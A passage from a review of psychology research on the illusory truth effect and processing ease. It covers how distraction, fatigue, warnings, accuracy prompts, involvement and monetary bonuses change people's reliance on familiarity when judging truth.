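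Begg and colleagues found that impaired recollection left the influence of familiarity unchanged. The calculation assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent, so the estimates will be somewhat wrong if the statements people remember best also feel most familiar.

Losing the memory of a source therefore differs from trusting ease more, because in the lens model the weight of ease stays the same while another cue disappears. The example shows that this loss doesn't make people more gullible in general, since the distracted listeners also believed the truthful source less (68 percent instead of 80). Asking people to judge carefully cannot supply a memory they never formed, but showing the source next to the statement at the time of judgment can replace it.

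Attentive people can also fail to use what they know about a source. In *Reading is believing*, undergraduates read statements from a reliable source and an unreliable one. Repetition made statements from both sources seem more valid, even when the students learned before reading which source was unreliable.

Evidence also conflicts on whether distraction makes this failure worse. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s, people read crime reports in which print colour marked some statements as false. Those who had to search for digits while reading the false statements later remembered more of them as true, and were more influenced by them when proposing prison terms.

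Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted this experiment for listeners. One voice read the true statements and another the false ones, and the students knew which was which. Half of the 74 students in the analysis had to count forms of the French verb "avoir" as they listened. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other less serious. The students judged the perpetrator of the crime made to sound worse more severely, by 0.48 standard deviations with distraction and 0.57 without it. The two figures did not differ significantly (p = .70), so there was no sign that full attention helped the students ignore the false statements.

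Perhaps people cannot easily remove single statements from a coherent story, whether or not they are distracted. In another of their experiments, Pantazi and colleagues found a weaker bias when the statements came as a list. These experiments did not compare repeated statements with new ones, so they concern how well people disregard false information rather than how much they rely on processing ease.

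### Eight characters in mind

Garcia-Marques and colleagues applied load during the judgment instead, in the experiment with taped statements described earlier, where half of the students had to keep eight characters in mind. The researchers also told half of the students in each condition to give their first, intuitive judgment, and the other half to judge carefully and accurately. This made four groups, and these are the shares of statements that each group rated as true:

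| | Repeated statements | New statements | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive, no load | 85% | 46% | 39 points |
| Intuitive, load | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| Careful, no load | 71% | 46% | 25 points |
| Careful, load | 81% | 41% | 40 points |

The group that judged carefully and without load had the smallest truth effect. On the seven-point scale, it rated repeated statements 1.03 points truer than new ones, while the difference averaged about 1.6 points in the other three groups. The researchers had predicted this pattern from dual-process theories.

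Load alone did not have this effect. It slightly reduced the truth effect among students who were judging intuitively, and made no detectable difference when averaged over both kinds of instruction. It mattered only to people who were trying to be careful, and seems to have cancelled the benefit of their care.

Careful students may have benefited because they thought harder about what the statements said, or because they remembered that a statement was on the tape and so discounted its familiarity. The statements were so obscure that thinking about their content could not have helped much. Remembering the tape is at least as likely an explanation, and Jacoby's third experiment shows that load can prevent this kind of remembering.

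The second experiment removed this ambiguity because all the statements in the judgment phase were new. The researchers varied ease through colour contrast, showing 62 students some statements in strong blue or orange on a white background and others in pale shades that were hard to read. The students again judged intuitively or carefully, with or without eight characters to remember.

Contrast had no overall effect on truth ratings, which averaged 4.22 for both clear and pale print. But the three groups that lacked capacity or motivation rated the clearly printed statements slightly truer (p = .047), while the careful group without load rated them less true (p = .007). Across both careful groups, the average was only slightly lower for clear print (4.23) than for pale print (4.33).

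Garcia-Marques and colleagues had not expected a reversal. They suggest that careful students noticed the print's effect on them, considered it irrelevant to truth, and overcorrected. On this view, repetition is different because people regard familiarity as a reasonable sign of truth, so they reduce its influence without reversing it. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* supports part of this account, concluding that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people do not interpret and use this ease automatically. If interpretation requires capacity, load should interfere with it. However, the explanation of the reversal came after the results, and it implies that attentive judges can be biased against clear print.

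The response times also suggest that people who have to remember something may still judge reasonably well if they are allowed to slow down. The careful students took 10.6 seconds per statement without a memory load and 8.8 seconds with one, while the intuitive students without a load took 5.1. There was no deadline, and the researchers think that students with a load used extra time to make up for their reduced working memory capacity.

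These experiments provide the most direct evidence that load during judgment increases reliance on ease, but the evidence is not strong. The decisive results are three-way interactions with p-values of .020 and .036, and the groups were small for detecting interactions, with about 28 students each in the first experiment and 15 or 16 in the second. In the group that mattered most, the effect was smaller in one experiment and reversed in the other.

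### Load and the ease of retrieval

Greifeneder and Bless (2007), in *Relying on accessible content versus accessibility experiences*, tested how load affects judgments based on how easily arguments come to mind. In their first experiment, 87 students at the University of Mannheim thought of either two or five arguments for a new quarterly fee for visiting the doctor. As with the assertiveness ratings described earlier, a higher rating after two arguments, the easier task, suggests that people judged by ease, while a higher rating after five suggests that they judged by content.

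After the students had found either two or five arguments, half of them had to remember an eight-digit number while answering four questions about the fee, with seven seconds for each. This load began too late to affect which arguments came to mind or how easily. On a nine-point scale, the students under load rated the fee 3.81 after two arguments and 2.81 after five. The other students rated it 3.46 after two and 4.29 after five. So the students under load seemed to judge the fee by how easily the arguments had come to mind, and the others by what the arguments said.

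Because the students under load also had a time limit, this experiment cannot separate the effects of load and time pressure. In the second experiment, all 80 students had to remember a number, either two or eight digits long, which made the two conditions more alike. The students recalled two or eight occasions on which they had been assertive and then rated their own assertiveness. Those remembering eight digits rated themselves higher after recalling two occasions (5.46) than after recalling eight (4.82), while those remembering two digits rated themselves higher after recalling eight occasions (5.65) than after recalling two (4.40).

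Response times supported the idea that the two groups judged differently. Students remembering two digits took longer to rate themselves after recalling eight occasions than after recalling two (5.9 against 4.7 seconds), which is consistent with weighing each occasion. Those remembering eight digits took about four seconds in either case, which is consistent with using ease as a single cue, since they would then have no more to consider after eight occasions than after two.

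In both experiments, load significantly changed the effect of the number of arguments or occasions. The evidence that students under load judged by ease is weaker, because the differences within the loaded groups (3.81 against 2.81, and 5.46 against 4.82) were not significant by the usual standard, even in the more lenient one-tailed tests. The clearest result was that students who had to remember only two digits judged by content.

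The experiments also set ease and content against each other, so each comparison shows only which had more influence on the judgment. They are good evidence that load changes the relative influence of the two, but load may have made people rely less on content without making them rely more on ease.

A third experiment, with 43 students, showed that load does not force people to rely on ease. All had to remember eight digits, and the screen turned yellow while they were thinking of arguments about the fee. Some students were told that the colour had no effect on them. They tended to judge by ease, rating the fee more favourably after thinking of two arguments (6.11) than after five (4.79). Others were told that yellow was making it easier or harder to think of arguments. They judged by content despite the load, rating the fee 3.59 after two arguments and 5.41 after five. They evidently had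 enough capacity to use the content once they had a reason to distrust their feeling of ease.

### A second task that weakens the truth effect

Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, preregistered the prediction that distraction would enlarge the truth effect. They thought that a second task would distract people from whether statements were true and make them less sceptical. Their results instead suggested that distraction can reduce the effect.

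Participants read trivia statements, spent ten minutes on unrelated reading, and then rated repeated and new statements on a six-point scale. Those with a second task saw each statement for three seconds before an underline appeared under one word. In the vowel task, they had to say whether the word had fewer than three vowels, and in the shoebox task, whether the thing it named was bigger than a shoebox.

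In the first experiment, 132 online participants did the vowel task, the shoebox task or no second task. Those with a second task did it in both phases. The truth effect did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .22).

The second experiment used only the vowel task and varied when it occurred, with 181 online participants in four groups. The third repeated this design with 162 university students. The size of the truth effect, in points on the rating scale, was:

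| When people counted vowels | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| Exposure phase only | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Judgment phase only | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both phases | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The truth effect differed significantly between the groups in both experiments (p = .033 and p = .001). It was largest without a second task and smallest when people had one in both phases. The first experiment is therefore puzzling, because its participants also did the task in both phases but showed no clear reduction in the effect.

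The results for the group distracted only during judgment are the most comparable with those of Garcia-Marques and colleagues, but they are less certain than they appear in the table. The difference between this group and the group without a task was about one standard error in the second experiment (0.61 against 0.41) and just under two in the third (1.26 against 0.79). Either difference could be due to chance. The experiments provide no evidence that distraction during judgment enlarges the truth effect, but they don't firmly establish that it shrinks the effect.

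Ly and colleagues explain the reduction with the referential theory, in which repetition works by linking the parts of a statement in memory. Someone who is counting the vowels in one word thinks less about the meaning of the whole sentence. They then form fewer links at the first encounter, or use them less at the second, so repetition adds less ease. In terms of the lens model, people need not give ease less weight for the effect to shrink, because repeated and new statements differ less in ease.

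This explanation also fits their finding that, in all three experiments, people who did the second task more accurately showed a larger truth effect. The correlation was about 0.25 when the researchers combined these experiments with an earlier one. In the first two experiments, the most accurate people showed about the same truth effect as people without a second task, perhaps because they could count vowels and still take in the sentence.

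But inattention could also produce the correlation. Participants who click through a study without reading will miscount vowels and give repeated and new statements similar ratings. Inattention can't so easily explain the differences between the groups, because the participants who counted vowels were chosen at random. It could still explain them if the tedium of counting made people stop reading properly.

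Distraction during exposure weakened the effect of repetition here but had left false fame intact, possibly because the materials differed. A name can become familiar as a unit, whereas the truth of a sentence depends on how its parts fit together. *Manipulation of Attention at Study* reports a result for single words similar to the one for names. People who had named the colour of a word's print instead of reading the word were worse at recognising it later, but earlier exposure sped up their responses to it as much as if they had read it.

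The difference from Begg's result may instead be due to source information. Begg's statements came with information about their source, and distraction erased the memory that would have led people to reject some of them. The trivia in the vowel experiments came with no such information. Distraction during exposure can therefore enlarge the truth effect by removing a reason for doubt, or reduce it by preventing people from taking in the sentence, depending on which matters more in a given task.

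The type of load probably also matters during judgment. Remembering eight characters takes up memory without involving the sentence being judged, while counting vowels draws attention to the surface of the sentence just before people judge it. Keeping complicated rating rules in mind is like the first task, and marking spelling mistakes before judging accuracy is closer to the second. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of load directly.

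### Fatigue

Fatigue differs from load in that a tired person may be doing only one thing but find it harder to keep up the effort, while a distracted person is doing two things at once. Tired people may therefore be more like the students who judged intuitively than like those who had characters to remember. This is only an analogy, because none of the experiments described here compared how much tired and rested people relied on ease.

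A simple theory once seemed to fill this gap. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, leaving less for later tasks. In their best-known experiment, hungry people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. If systematic processing drew on the same resource, using it up should make people judge by ease.

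This depletion effect has not held up well in large replications. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues coordinated one in 2016 with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which did not differ reliably from zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported another in 2021 with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, and found an effect of 0.06. With effects this small, there is little reason to expect a few minutes of demanding work to change how people use processing ease in their judgments. But the replications used short laboratory tasks, so they do not show that people judge as well after six hours of work as after one.

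Evidence from long stretches of real work is harder to interpret. Zhihan Wang, Jiaxin Pei and Jun Li analysed more than 30 million grades at the University of Michigan, where the software listed students' work alphabetically by default. Students whose names came late in the alphabet received slightly lower grades, and the pattern reversed when instructors graded from Z to A. Graders seem to become harsher as they grade more work. Fatigue could explain this, but graders may also lose patience with repeated mistakes or adjust their standards after seeing more work.

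Harsher grades from a tired grader do not imply greater reliance on ease, since the grader may take two points off legible and illegible essays alike. To detect a change in reliance on ease, researchers would have to vary the legibility of equally good essays and compare how much higher the legible ones score early and late in a session. They would also have to randomize the order of the essays so that early and late ones did not differ systematically.

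## Asking for careful judgment: accuracy instructions, warnings and second answers

An organiser who cannot remove distractions can still ask people to take care, which is cheaper than paying them for accuracy. Researchers have tested several such requests, mostly with repeated statements:

| Request | When it comes | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the truth of each statement | At the first encounter | Checks the statement against what they know |
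| Read the statement as a question | At the first encounter, sometimes also at judgment | Considers something open instead of something asserted |
| Heed a warning that some statements are false | Before the exposure phase, the judgment phase or both | Reads or judges more sceptically |
| Give a second answer | Right after a fast first answer | Reconsiders without a time limit |

### Rating truth at the first encounter

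In many truth-effect experiments, people first read statements or rate how interesting they are. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, had some participants rate the truth of the statements instead. The researchers mixed true statements with the false ones they were studying, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

In their first experiment, 103 online participants rated 60 statements for either interest or truth, and then rated the truth of these and 60 new ones on a six-point scale. Participants who had first rated interest rated repeated falsehoods 2.85 and new ones 2.69, a small but significant truth effect. Those who had first rated truth showed no such effect, with ratings of 2.69 for repeated falsehoods and 2.74 for new ones.

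Rating truth may simply have made people think longer (5.6 seconds per statement instead of 4.1) or doubt everything more. In either case it should also help with subjects that people know nothing about. Three further experiments, with students at Duke University, therefore added falsehoods that few could refute, such as the claim that Tolstoy wrote "The Brothers Karamazov". The second experiment used published norms to estimate what people knew, while the third and fourth tested each student's knowledge at the end. The fourth also put two days between the phases. These are the truth effects for falsehoods:

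| | Rated interest first: known / unknown | Rated truth first: known / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (percentage points) | +10 / +12 | −3 / +5 |
| Experiment 3 (scale points) | +0.29 / +0.14 | −0.12 / +0.15 |
| Experiment 4 (scale points, two days later) | +0.20 / +0.14 | −0.09 / +0.17 |

Students who had rated truth first showed no truth effect for falsehoods when they knew the correct answer, but they still showed one when they didn't. This dependence on knowledge was significant in the third and fourth experiments (p = .006 and p = .033) but not in the second (p = .133). Students who had rated interest knew just as much, but repetition still influenced their judgments, so they seem to have needed a prompt to use their knowledge.

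However, knowledge can't explain the results in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), because the statements described products from invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 statements, did arithmetic for about a minute, and then rated the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer. In the other experiment, 519 people also rated the statements' truth when they first read them, and repetition then had no significant effect on the later ratings (p = .175).

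Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement store a "true" or "false" tag with it, and later retrieve the tag instead of relying on processing ease. As evidence, they note that labeling some statements as advertising in the exposure phase significantly lowered later truth ratings only among people who had rated truth at first (p = .033). But the effect was about as large among people who had only read the statements (p = .052), so this is weak evidence for tags.

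It is not clear why rating truth helped with unknown statements in one study and hardly at all in the other. Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, whereas participants in the product study may have tried to be consistent. The product study also compared reading with rating across two separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to read or rate.

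People should gradually forget their earlier verdicts. Bell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder in which the truth effect returned after a week, even though people had rated truth at first. In the original 1977 experiment, people rated truth in every session and still came to believe the repeated statements more. Rating truth first usually seems to reduce the effect without removing it. An earlier meta-analysis found an average truth effect of 0.45 standard deviations in studies that asked for truth ratings at exposure and 0.62 in those that did not. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, also report a reduction for news headlines in two experiments with 575 participants.

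### Reading a statement as a question

Phrasing a claim as a question is a way to invite people to check it without requiring them to rate it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, showed people little-known facts either as statements or as questions, such as whether the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia. In the first experiment, with 100 participants, the truth effect was 0.87 standard deviations for statements and 0.24 for questions, which did not differ reliably from zero.

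Those participants saw questions in both phases, and people may find it odd to rate the truth of a question. The second experiment, with 325 participants, therefore included a group that first read questions but later judged ordinary statements. The truth effect was 1.04 in the group that saw statements in both phases and 0.31 across the two groups that first read questions. The latter two groups did not differ significantly (p = .139), so the effect seems to depend on the form in which people first read the sentence.

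In a third experiment, each of 235 people read some facts as statements and others as questions. The truth effect was again smaller for questions (0.16) than for statements (0.31). The effect for statements was much smaller than before, perhaps because the questions made people doubt everything they read. But people also saw each sentence for longer and were asked how certain they were, and either change could have reduced the effect.

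In the first two experiments, repetition sped up judgments of both questions and statements. Repeated questions were apparently as easy to process as repeated statements, but people relied less on that ease when judging truth. In terms of the lens model, the question format reduced the weight people gave to ease, whereas counting vowels probably reduces the ease itself. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that a question may make people think of other possible answers, such as Australia instead of Bolivia.

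Participants made their judgments immediately after reading, so these experiments do not show how long the benefit lasts. It may be brief, since people sometimes misremember a question as a statement.

### Warnings before reading and before judging

Many researchers routinely tell participants that some of the statements are false. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, tested what this does to the truth effect. Participants in their three experiments read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each and later judged these and 36 new ones. The experiments had 220, 282 and 404 participants. In the first, three to six days passed between the phases, and in the other two, about 20 minutes. These are the shares of claims that people judged true (the last column comes from the unrounded figures):

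| | New claims | Repeated claims | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no warning | 51% | 70% | 19 points |
| Experiment 1, warning before reading | 51% | 60% | 9 points |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 48% | 78% | 31 points |
| Experiment 2, warning before judging | 46% | 80% | 34 points |
| Experiment 2, warning before both | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
| Experiment 3, warning before judging | 49% | 76% | 27 points |
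| Experiment 3, warning before both | 50% | 61% | 11 points |

A one-sentence warning about false claims cut the truth effect by more than half when given before the exposure phase, but had no effect when given before the judgment phase. The results were the same whether the warning said that "some" or "half" of the claims were false.

A late warning probably adds little because a request to judge truth already implies that some claims are false. An early warning can change how people read. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are telling the truth, and that a warning suspends this assumption. Someone who then reads that a triathlon starts with cycling may wonder whether it starts with swimming, and this alternative comes to mind again later.

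The early warning was about as effective after several days as after 20 minutes. This counts against the alternative explanation that people remember a claim came from an unreliable list, because that memory should fade.

A request made as late as the judgment phase can work if it is more detailed. Jalbert and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which a general warning before the judgment phase did not reduce the truth effect, but an explanation of the effect with advice on how to resist it did. The request for careful judgment that helped some of Garcia-Marques's students also came only in the judgment phase.

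A meta-analysis that finds no effect of warnings need not contradict these experiments. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* objected that the first submitted version put early and late warnings in one category. The reviewer also said that many older articles don't give their instructions in full, so counting every unreported warning as absent would misclassify some studies.

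A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the truth effect is 0.6 standard deviations with no warning or a late one, and 0.3 with an early one. Thirty studies report a warning, early in 10 and late in 20, so their average effect is 0.5. Another 30 don't report a warning, but 15 of them gave an early one, so their average is 0.45. Comparing the two groups would suggest that warnings slightly increase the truth effect, even though early warnings halve it.

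Studies that ask for truth ratings at exposure blur the comparison further, because that request also tells people that some statements may be false.

### A fast answer, then a slow one

Another way to study careful judgment is the two-response method, in which the same person answers each item twice. People first answer quickly, often while holding something in memory, and then see the item again and take as long as they like to answer. Researchers use the change between the two answers to estimate what deliberation adds.

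In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) used this method to test whether deliberation makes people more accurate about political news or just better at defending their own side. In their main experiment, 1,012 participants judged whether each of 16 headlines accurately described a real event. One group gave a first answer within seven seconds, the average reading time in a pretest, while remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid. They then saw the headline again and answered without the dots or the time limit. A comparison group answered once, with neither constraint.

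Second answers were more accurate than first ones. The reported coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by roughly a third, while the odds of accepting a true one hardly changed. The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline favored the participant's political side, so deliberation did not make people more partisan.

The first answer could still influence the second, however, perhaps because people stay close to a quick answer they have just committed to. In a pretest with 623 participants and politically neutral headlines, people giving an unhurried second answer distinguished true from false less well than people who had responded only once (p = .018). In the main experiment, this also happened with headlines that went against participants' politics, but not with headlines that matched their politics.

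These results are about accuracy, not reliance on ease. Bago and colleagues did not vary how often people had seen a headline or how clearly it was printed, so the second answers may have improved because people read the headline properly, recalled more about the subject, or trusted their first impression less.

To measure reliance on ease, researchers would have to use both repeated and new headlines and calculate

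(repeated − new, first answer) − (repeated − new, second answer).

A positive result would mean that the truth effect shrank when people reconsidered. But the effect could also shrink without any deliberation, because by the second answer even a new headline has appeared once, a few seconds earlier, and has become easier to process. A control group that gives two unhurried answers would show how much of the change comes from seeing the headline again.

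### The risk of overcorrection

People who try to correct for ease have to guess how much it has influenced them, and they can guess too high. The careful students who rated clearly printed statements less true than pale ones may have done this. In the lens model, a judge overcorrects by giving ease less weight than its validity justifies. A negative weight, which treats ease as a sign of falsehood, is an obvious example. A weight of zero is also an overcorrection if easy statements are true more often, as they tend to be in everyday life, because it ignores useful information.

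In the experiments on truth ratings, questions and warnings, repeated statements never became significantly less believable than new ones. But the warnings did not make people more accurate either. Jalbert and colleagues found that early warnings lowered belief in repeated claims by about the same amount whether they were true or false. Discrimination did not improve, and in one comparison it fell, from a d′ of 0.22 to 0.07 for repeated claims. (That was one of many comparisons, with p = .047, so it may be chance.)

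How much such general doubt lowers accuracy depends on how many of the claims are true. Suppose people accept 70 percent of repeated claims without a warning and 60 percent with one, as in the first warning experiment, and cannot tell true claims from false ones. If half of 100 repeated claims are true, they judge 50 correctly with or without the warning. If 80 are true, they judge 62 correctly without the warning (56 true claims accepted and 6 false ones rejected) and 56 with it (48 accepted and 8 rejected).

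People may also be too sceptical to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled data from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. They found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. A general call for scepticism pushes people who are already too sceptical further in that direction.

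The second answers about headlines did not have this drawback, since people rejected more false headlines without rejecting more true ones. A chance to think lets people use what they know about a particular claim, whereas after a warning they know only that some of the information is wrong and may be unable to find out which.

### Before reading, or after a preference has formed

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two texts, and nearly all that varied ease did so through repetition. We therefore have to infer how the results apply to ratings of longer texts, but the timing of a request for careful judgment probably matters there too. A request made before reading can change how people read, because they can check each claim as they reach it and ask what else might be true. If the request comes after they have formed a preference, they can apply it only to what they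 remember or are willing to reread.

Asking people to reconsider is therefore more useful if they see the text again, as they did with the headlines, and if the request names something to check, such as a date or a calculation. A reminder that one of the answers may contain errors is more like the late warning that had no effect. Because a first choice can bias the second towards the same answer, an organiser who wants an independent second opinion should ask someone who has not yet chosen.

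Even an instruction at the start of a session comes too late for claims that a rater has already met elsewhere.

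## Giving judges a reason to be accurate: involvement, accountability and bonuses

Telling people to judge carefully gives them no reason to do so. They may try harder if the subject affects them personally, if they will have to explain their judgment to someone, or if they earn money for being right. Dual-process theories predict that each of these will make people rely less on processing ease.

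### Involvement and ease of retrieval

In 1998, Alexander Rothman and Norbert Schwarz asked male students to recall either three or eight of their own habits. Some were asked for habits that raised their risk of heart disease, and others for habits that lowered it. The students then rated how vulnerable they were to the disease. Rothman and Schwarz assumed that the question would matter more to students with a family history of heart disease.

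Students without a family history of heart disease judged by ease. They felt more vulnerable after recalling three risky habits, which came to mind easily, than after recalling eight. Those with a family history judged by content and felt more vulnerable after recalling eight. The heuristic-systematic model predicts this pattern. However, family history was not randomly assigned, and men whose relatives have had heart disease may also know more about its causes, so the difference could be due to knowledge instead of involvement.

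Zakary Tormala, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol reported the opposite pattern in 2002. Students listed either a few or many arguments for a proposal and then reported their attitude toward it. The ease-of-retrieval effect appeared mainly among students who were thinking hard about the issue. Tormala and colleagues explain this by self-validation, the idea that people are more confident a thought is right when it comes to mind easily. In their data, confidence in the arguments helped explain the effect on attitudes.

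Self-validation gives ease a different role from the one it has in the additive lens model:

judgment = confidence × content.

In an invented example, each argument adds one unit of support, multiplied by the person's confidence in it. Someone who easily finds two arguments has a confidence of 0.9 in them, which gives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 units. Someone who struggles to find eight has a confidence of 0.2, which gives 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The person with fewer arguments is more favourable, even though both weighed everything they had thought of. Ease in this model only strengthens or weakens people's thoughts, so it has no influence on people who ignore those thoughts, whereas in the additive model it can sway a judgment by itself.

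Self-validation can account for the results of Rothman and Schwarz's involved students. If confidence in the eight examples is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the examples add up to 2.4 units, and the judgment follows content rather than ease. The account has more trouble with the uninvolved students, because it predicts that ease should have had little or no effect on them.

The experiments by Greifeneder and Bless also fit this explanation poorly. People need some mental capacity to consider how far they trust their own thoughts, yet students with a memory load seemed to judge by ease and those without one by content. Both groups of students also thought of arguments about a policy, so the disagreement isn't simply due to some studies asking for arguments and others for memories of one's own habits.

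People who hardly think about a question may use ease as a quick cue, while people who think about it a great deal may notice that their arguments were hard to find and trust those arguments less. Involvement could then reduce reliance on ease up to a point and increase it beyond that. To test this, researchers would need an experiment with at least three levels of involvement and a measure of confidence.

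People who are trying to find many arguments for a proposal may also think of arguments against it. In 2007, Tormala, Petty, Briñol and Falces found that such unrequested thoughts contribute to the ease-of-retrieval effect. A person who listed eight arguments in favour may be lukewarm because she also thought of three objections, in which case she is judging by the content of her thoughts rather than by how easily they came to mind.

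Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson's 2018 meta-analysis leaves room for such explanations. They combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies and found a medium-sized average effect, though publication bias may have inflated it substantially. About a third to a half of the effect operated through felt ease, meaning that the number of examples changed how easy the task felt and this feeling changed the judgment. This supports the usual explanation but leaves much of the effect to other causes. It doesn't settle the dispute about involvement, because ease would play a part whether it acts as a direct cue or as a source of confidence.

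Requiring conscientious judges to give many reasons may therefore backfire. A judge who chooses the better of two answers for one excellent reason, and then has to come up with four more, may start to doubt the choice.

### Repeated arguments, weak and strong

Wesley Moons, Diane Mackie and Teresa Garcia-Marques studied involvement and repetition together in 2009. Their participants read persuasive arguments, some strong and some weak, and saw some of them twice. Participants had either high or low motivation to think about what the arguments said.

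When people gave the content little thought, repetition made both strong and weak arguments more persuasive. When they were motivated to think about it more, repetition no longer made weak arguments more persuasive, as dual-process theories predict.

A motivated reader can find an argument's strengths and weaknesses in the text, for example by noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. But studying a trivia statement such as "Persians built the first windmills" more carefully won't show whether it is true.

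### Paying for correct answers

In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) tested whether the truth effect persists when mistakes cost money. They recruited 321 people on a university campus in Cologne and paid each 4 euros. Participants first read 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged these and 60 new ones as true or false, with no time limit.

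A third of the participants gained 10 cents for every correct answer and lost 10 cents for every wrong one, so they could earn up to 12 euros extra. Another third gained or lost 5 cents per answer, and the rest received no bonus. Nobody's balance could fall below zero. The two bonus groups learned before the exposure phase how much they could earn, but not how the experimenters would calculate the bonus.

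Participants called 63 percent of the repeated statements true and 51 percent of the new ones. They also had a little knowledge, since they accepted 59 percent of the factually true statements and 55 percent of the false ones. The bonus did not significantly change the truth effect (p = .128) or their use of knowledge (p = .107). It did slow them down, from 3.8 seconds per statement without a bonus to 4.3 with the medium bonus and 4.2 with the high one.

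Speckmann and Unkelbach also pooled the two bonus groups and compared them with the group that had no bonus. The truth effect was slightly smaller with a bonus (p = .048), and they report averages of 12.1 points with a bonus and 13.4 without. But a gap of 1.3 points is too small to produce that p-value, given how much participants varied. The test statistic implies a gap of about four points, so the published averages may contain an error. A four-point reduction would be worth having if it were real, but the researchers had not planned this test, and the result was no longer significant when they excluded two people who had answered "false" to everything. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by a factor of 6.4.

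The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit of the bonus than against a modest one. Everyone, including the control group, also learned before reading the statements that half of them were false. Jalbert and colleagues had found that such a warning more than halves the truth effect, so the bonus could reduce only the remaining effect.

Nadia Brashier and David Rand obtained a similar result with more people and smaller payments, as Nieman Lab describes in *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth is not a sure bet to accuracy* (2021). In two online experiments with about 600 participants each, people rated how interesting 16 statements were and then judged these and 16 new ones as true or false. Half of the participants could win a dollar if one of their answers, picked at random, was correct. The offer did not improve accuracy, even in the second experiment,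 where a reminder accompanied every statement. But the incentive was weak, since each additional correct answer was worth only a few cents on average, so Speckmann and Unkelbach's 10 cents per answer is a stronger test.

### Why a bonus may not help

The payment rule in Cologne rewarded knowledge but didn't necessarily penalize relying on repetition. Half of the repeated statements were true. Someone who knew nothing about them and called 63 percent true would get 63 percent of the true ones and 37 percent of the false ones right, an average of 50 percent. Calling only 51 percent true would give the same average. Relying on repetition lost people money only when it overrode something they knew, and these participants knew very little. Those with the high bonus answered 52.1 percent of the statements correctly, which at 10 cents won or lost per answer comes to about 50 cents out of a possible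 12 euros.

Speckmann (2022), in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*, reports experiments with Unkelbach in which a cartoon adviser appeared under each statement in the judgment phase and called it true or false. One adviser was always right, and his advice was labeled "100%". The other was guessing, and his advice was labeled "50%". The instructions explained the labels. Half of the participants gained or lost 10 cents per answer, and the other half received no bonus.

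Anyone who wanted the money could simply have followed the reliable adviser. These are the shares of statements that people called true even though this adviser had called them false:

| | Experiment 1 (200 people) | Experiment 2 (205 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 25% | 24% |
| New statements | 21% | 19% |
| All statements, with a bonus | 20% | 18% |
| All statements, without a bonus | 27% | 25% |

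The bonus made people follow the reliable adviser more often, but the difference was only just significant in the first experiment (p = .040) and just missed significance in the second (p = .059). The bonus did not detectably change the influence of repetition, which remained at four or five points. People who departed from the adviser's advice were still more likely to do so for a statement they had seen before.

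Oddly, some participants rejected advice they knew to be correct. The instructions let participants decide how to combine the advice with their own intuition and knowledge, so some may have treated the task as a quiz and wanted to answer for themselves. Responses to the reliable adviser also varied widely between people, which suggests that most nearly always followed him and a minority often ignored him. The repetition effect in these conditions may come largely from that minority.

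The second experiment also compared statements about subjects that people found more interesting, such as medicine and politics, with ordinary trivia. The truth effect was larger for the interesting subjects, at 5.7 points against 2.7 (p = .008), although it should have been smaller if involvement protects people from repetition. Speckmann considers this consistent with the referential theory, perhaps because people have more stored in memory about subjects that interest them, which gives repetition more to connect. However, the two sets did not differ greatly in relevance, which participants rated at 5.0 on a nine-point scale for the interesting statements and 4.2 for the others.

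People who don't know that ease is misleading them also have no reason to resist it. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* compared participants' predictions about the truth effect with their actual judgments two days later. Participants underestimated repetition's influence, more so for themselves than for others. Such a person who wants to earn a bonus will spend the extra time searching her memory, and won't think to discount the feeling that a statement sounds right. The detailed explanation mentioned in the previous section can make people aware of the problem, but Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) found in *Unveiling the truth* that it worked only once they had checked that people understood it.

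Speckmann and Unkelbach add that participants had little reason to distrust ease even if they noticed it, because ease is a reasonable guide to truth in everyday life. Greifeneder and Bless gave students such a reason by telling them that a yellow screen was affecting their thinking, and those students judged by content without being paid to.

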